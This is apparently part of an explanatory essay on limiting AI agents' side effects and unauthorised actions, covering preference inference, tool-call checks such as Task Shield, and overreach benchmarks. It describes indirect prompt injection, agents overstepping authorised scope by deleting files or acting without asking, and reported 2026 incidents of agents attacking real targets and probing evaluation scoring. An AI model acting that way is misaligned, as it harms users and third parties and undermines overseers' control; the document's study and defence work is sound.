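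In the workshop, the agent would ask about the vase only if breaking it saved time. It would never ask about the oil, because wiping it up doesn't improve any plan for making clips. The person's reaction causes more trouble, because the constraint covers every state in which the shelves are down, whoever took them down. Until the owner says the shelves may come down, the agent can either make no clips or stop the person from responding, and stopping the person is worth 0.45. So unless the designer also lists the person's freedom to respond as a locked feature, this rule leads to the same interference as the whitelist did.

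### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

An agent may be able to learn some of the answers without asking. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place already reflects what they want. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, the people there have probably been walking around it.

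Their method considers many possible sets of preferences θ. For each, it adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the state s₀ in which the robot finds the world:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

It picks the θ that makes the observed state most probable, and adds the resulting reward to the reward for the robot's task. As a simplified example, suppose an owner who didn't care about a vase would have had an even chance of breaking it on each of five trips across the room, while an owner who cared would never have broken it. An intact vase is then 32 times as likely if the owner cares. But if the vase stands where the owner never walks, it would be intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether the owner cares.

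In the experiments, Shah and colleagues' robot avoided a vase that nobody had mentioned. Another experiment included a battery-powered toy train, though the robot's stated task was only to reach a door. One battery was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that someone wanted it to run and put in the remaining battery. Agents with impact penalties, either relative reachability or a penalty on any change, let the train stop because they counted using up a battery as a side effect. But when the vase was far from the person's usual route, Shah and colleagues' robot walked straight through it, while the agents with penalties went around.

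The robot also inferred that the person disliked batteries, since wanting to get rid of batteries would explain the missing one about as well. These worlds were small, and the robot had built-in knowledge of exactly how they worked and which features to look at. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced this knowledge with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards. In a simulator for robot movement, the system could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it.

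Unlike relative reachability, the method can distinguish the vase from the oil, but its conclusion about the oil depends on how long the oil has been there. If the owner has worked around the puddle for months, the agent will infer that the owner doesn't mind it and will leave it alone. The agent can learn little about the person's reaction from the state of the workshop, because that reaction hasn't happened yet. The agent might also infer from the shelves being up that people want them up, and then stop the person from taking them down.

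### Checking each tool call against the request

A language-model agent usually receives a request in plain words and acts through separate tool calls, such as sending an email or reading a file. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) checks every call against the request before the call runs, to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an agent asked to summarise a web page might find a line telling it to send its notes to Alice.

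One language model extracts the tasks T_u from the user's messages. It then scores how much each proposed call e contributes to each task t, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores:

$$C(e)=\sum_{t\in T_u}c(e,t)$$

If the total is zero, the system blocks the call and reminds the agent of what the user wanted. Preparation counts as a contribution, so when the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores highly.

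Task Shield's rule is close to the granular form of intent verification. Both rules examine one step at a time and accept any step that helps by any amount, but intent verification requires the step to help the agent's goal, while Task Shield requires it to help the user's request. If a hidden instruction has persuaded the agent that its job is to write to Alice, sending the notes advances the agent's goal and passes intent verification. Task Shield should block that step because it does nothing for the summary the user requested.

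Task Shield only requires a step to be useful for the request, so it also avoids the comparison with waiting that made intent verification so strict. An agent may therefore make a clip with time to spare, cut the wire for a clip it will bend later, or step around the baby on its way to the coffee. However, Task Shield relies on a language model's judgment instead of an exact calculation, and that judgment can be wrong.

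Jia and colleagues tested the check on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. These are their results for the strongest attack, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 69.07% | 50.08% |
| Repeat the user's request | 27.82% | 84.54% | 67.25% |
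| Classifier that looks for injected text | 7.95% | 41.24% | 21.14% |
| Choose the relevant tools in advance | 6.84% | 72.16% | 56.28% |
| Task Shield | 2.07% | 73.20% | 69.79% |

Successful attacks fell sharply. The apparent gain in ordinary tasks is about four tasks out of 97, each run once, so it probably means only that the check did little harm. Jia and colleagues caution that attackers could adapt to the check, since the language model that does the scoring can be misled. They tested only one benchmark and one family of models.

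### What later checks block, and what they cost

Later work has examined how strict such a check should be. The check in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) accepts a tool unless it is completely unrelated to the task. This allows preparatory steps, but also lets through anything with a plausible connection to the request.

Choosing the tools in advance is cruder still, but it works well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compared defences on 76 AgentDojo tasks. When a model picked the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of the tasks, about as many as with no defence. Further restrictions on what each tool could access, and on the order of tool calls, lowered the attack success rate by only a few more percentage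 points. It is still unclear how much those restrictions would interfere with users' tasks, because the comparison applied them to recordings of finished runs. After a blocked call, a live agent might find another way to complete the user's task or to carry out the attack.

A harmful call can also be the same type of action that the task requires. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), this was true of 14 (78%) of the cases that a check on intent missed. In 12 of those 14, the harmful call created a calendar event. To catch such calls, a check has to examine details such as who receives an email or where data goes. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) does this, and blocked all 20 attacks in a small replayed test. It also rejected 5 of 20 harmless tasks because they referred to a database or web address by an alias, which the check treated as a mismatch. A plain list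 of approved domains did about as well against the attacks and rejected none of the harmless tasks, though only because the test used so few legitimate domains.

An agent can get details wrong even when nobody is attacking it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a user who wants to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent sends Daniel $30 instead. A loose check for relevance might well accept this payment. Even the exact text of a shell command may not reveal what it does, since a script can do more than its name suggests. The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) therefore judges a command by its consequences before the changes become permanent, and can roll them back.

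Blocking everything that the user didn't write would also fail, because an agent sometimes needs details from other sources. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from each of 89 programming tasks and put it in a file that the agent would come across, next to an unrelated instruction. They scored each agent by multiplying how often it used the detail successfully by how often it ignored the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 used the detail successfully 85% of the time but ignored the instruction only 27% of the time, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, from rates of 77% and 94%, although the two models were about equally good at the original tasks. The researchers also tested six defences against prompt injection, and found that suppressing the unrelated instructions tended to suppress the necessary details too.

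### Helpful steps that nobody authorised

So far the check has been whether a step serves the request, but a step can serve a request without the user having allowed it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant whose user wants recipe suggestions. Recording sound in the kitchen might help by revealing which ingredients are available, but asking for recipes doesn't give the assistant permission to record.

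*Task Success Is Not Enough*, the study of office tasks mentioned at the start, defines a breach in terms of permission alone:

$$\text{breach}=W\setminus\bigl(A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}}\bigr)$$

A change made by the agent is a breach if the user didn't authorise it and it isn't minor, routine bookkeeping, however useful it is. An ambiguous request explicitly authorises nothing, so the agent should ask before changing anything. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that agents acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, although their instructions told them to ask. Across all tasks, the rate of breaches ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though the two models completed similar shares of the work. Newer models may do better, but the spread suggests that being good at a task doesn't make a model more likely to stay within what the user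 authorised.

This kind of test requires someone to decide what each request permits. The guidelines for *VeriHarm-Bench* count an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. This resembles the necessity test considered earlier as a way to relax intent verification, but it also considers what people normally expect. Deleting temporary files that the task created may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder isn't. *OverAct* (2026) is stricter and allows an agent to call only the tools that the user's literal words require, though the paper acknowledges that the user may have wanted more. Wiping up the oil would violate this standard, even though most workshop owners would be pleased.

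An agent can be much less likely to go too far when it is told clearly what it may do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 scenarios in which an agent could go too far while doing a harmless job. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder that contains the only copy of some passwords, in an old-looking file. Deleting that file is a kind of tidying, so it could pass a check on whether the step serves the request. On matched scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code went too far in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out what it could touch, and in 0.0% when it did. This gives users a reason to write the boundary down, but Qu and colleagues see it mainly as a warning to people who build benchmarks, because an agent that follows a written boundary hasn't shown that it can work one out.

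Software that makes the agent stop and ask helps even more. Qu and colleagues ran the same models in four coding products. In OpenHands, which asks before it continues, agents went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in the three more permissive products. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. But a user who has to approve everything will soon stop reading the questions. Zhang and colleagues set out to solve this problem, using an example with a robot and carpets.

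Agents also often make unrequested changes outside these scenarios. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the worst agents changed code they should have left alone in 59.33% of coding tasks and altered unrelated files in 21.50% of file-management tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that 10.20% of conflicts between agents and users began when the agent did more than the user had requested, sometimes because it treated a question about the code as permission to rewrite it.

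The table shows how these rules apply to the workshop if the owner has asked for clips and mentioned nothing else, and if breaking the vase saves no time.

| Rule | Break the vase while making a clip | Wipe up the oil | Prevent the reaction | Buy the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown features locked, agent may ask | forbids | forbids, never asks | may encourage | forbids unless the owner agrees |
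| Preferences inferred from the workshop | deters if people walk near the vase | depends on how long the oil has been there | may encourage | no guidance |
| Step must serve the request | allows | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Change must have permission | forbids | forbids unless the owner agrees | forbids | forbids unless the owner agrees |
| Intent verification, granular form | allows | forbids | forbids | allows |

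When the request and the agent's goal are both to make clips, checking that a step serves the request gives the same verdicts as intent verification on all four cases. Only the requirement for permission stops the agent both from breaking the vase and from preventing the reaction, while letting the owner approve the other two. It relies on the owner, or a model that stands in for the owner, to know where permission ends.

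### Developers' written rules

Companies that train language models also try to make the model respect such limits without a separate check. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is less strict than a ban on every unauthorised change, because it would let an agent make sensible assumptions and judge which effects need controlling.

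*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. The hope is that a model with good values will recognise when a side effect is unacceptable, even in a situation nobody listed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always follow the document.

Neither document contains a formula like Turner's, which would return the same verdict whoever applied it. Their advantage is that they can draw on an ordinary understanding of what a user would want, which intent verification lacks. How well this works has to be measured. Writing a rule down clearly isn't enough, because the agents that guessed in 38.8% of ambiguous office tasks had a plain written instruction to ask.

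### Agents that pursue the task too far

By definition, intent verification should let an action pass if it advances the agent's own objective, even if no user allowed it. A small example shows that the result can be worse than letting such an action pass. The workshop's owner asks the agent for some wire. The agent can make it in six steps or take it from the neighbour's store in three. u_A is 1 minus 0.1 for each step until the wire is ready.

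| First step | Best continuation for u_A | Steps until the wire is ready | Attainable u_A | Granular form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (∅) | take the neighbour's wire | 4 | 0.6 | allows |
| Start making wire | take the neighbour's wire | 4 | 0.6 | forbids |
| Set off for the neighbour's store | take the neighbour's wire | 3 | 0.7 | allows |

Intent verification allows the theft but rejects the first step of the honest route, because an unrestrained agent would abandon that route and steal the wire next door, as with the two-step clip. A check that each step serves the request would allow both routes, since both produce wire. An impact penalty might deter the theft, but intent verification itself favours it.

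Several incidents in 2026 seem to fit this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had some safeguards turned off. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective. CyberScoop notes that the agents in the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to solve an assigned challenge.

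One of those was the July attack by OpenAI agents on the software company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. An agent that knows how it will be scored can usually score higher, so if u_A is the score, steps towards learning this would tend to pass intent verification.

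The evidence from simulations is harder to interpret. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The model acted against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised 34 serious flags and Sol's raised 73. Both findings can be true, because a model may stay within limits in routine coding but exceed them in a hard security exercise. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised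 scope in internal tests.

These reports don't show whether a given action would have passed intent verification, because the test needs a written u_A and a language model doesn't have one. If u_A is the task as its operators worded it, an action passes only if it made success more attainable than waiting would have. The test would have forbidden actions that the agent had no good reason to expect to help, and some of the unsanctioned actions may have been of this kind. A percentage of runs with out-of-scope actions doesn't separate these from actions that would have passed. On this reading of u_A, any action that did help with the task would certainly have passed, and AISI's and METR's explanations suggest that many of the actions were at least attempts to help.

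An operator could write the limits into u_A, so that a solution obtained outside them is worth nothing. In the wire example, the theft would then fail the check, and making wire would pass because it would give 0.4, compared with 0.3 for waiting a step first. But the operator has to know the limits before the agent starts, and the agents in these tests found possibilities that nobody had thought to exclude.
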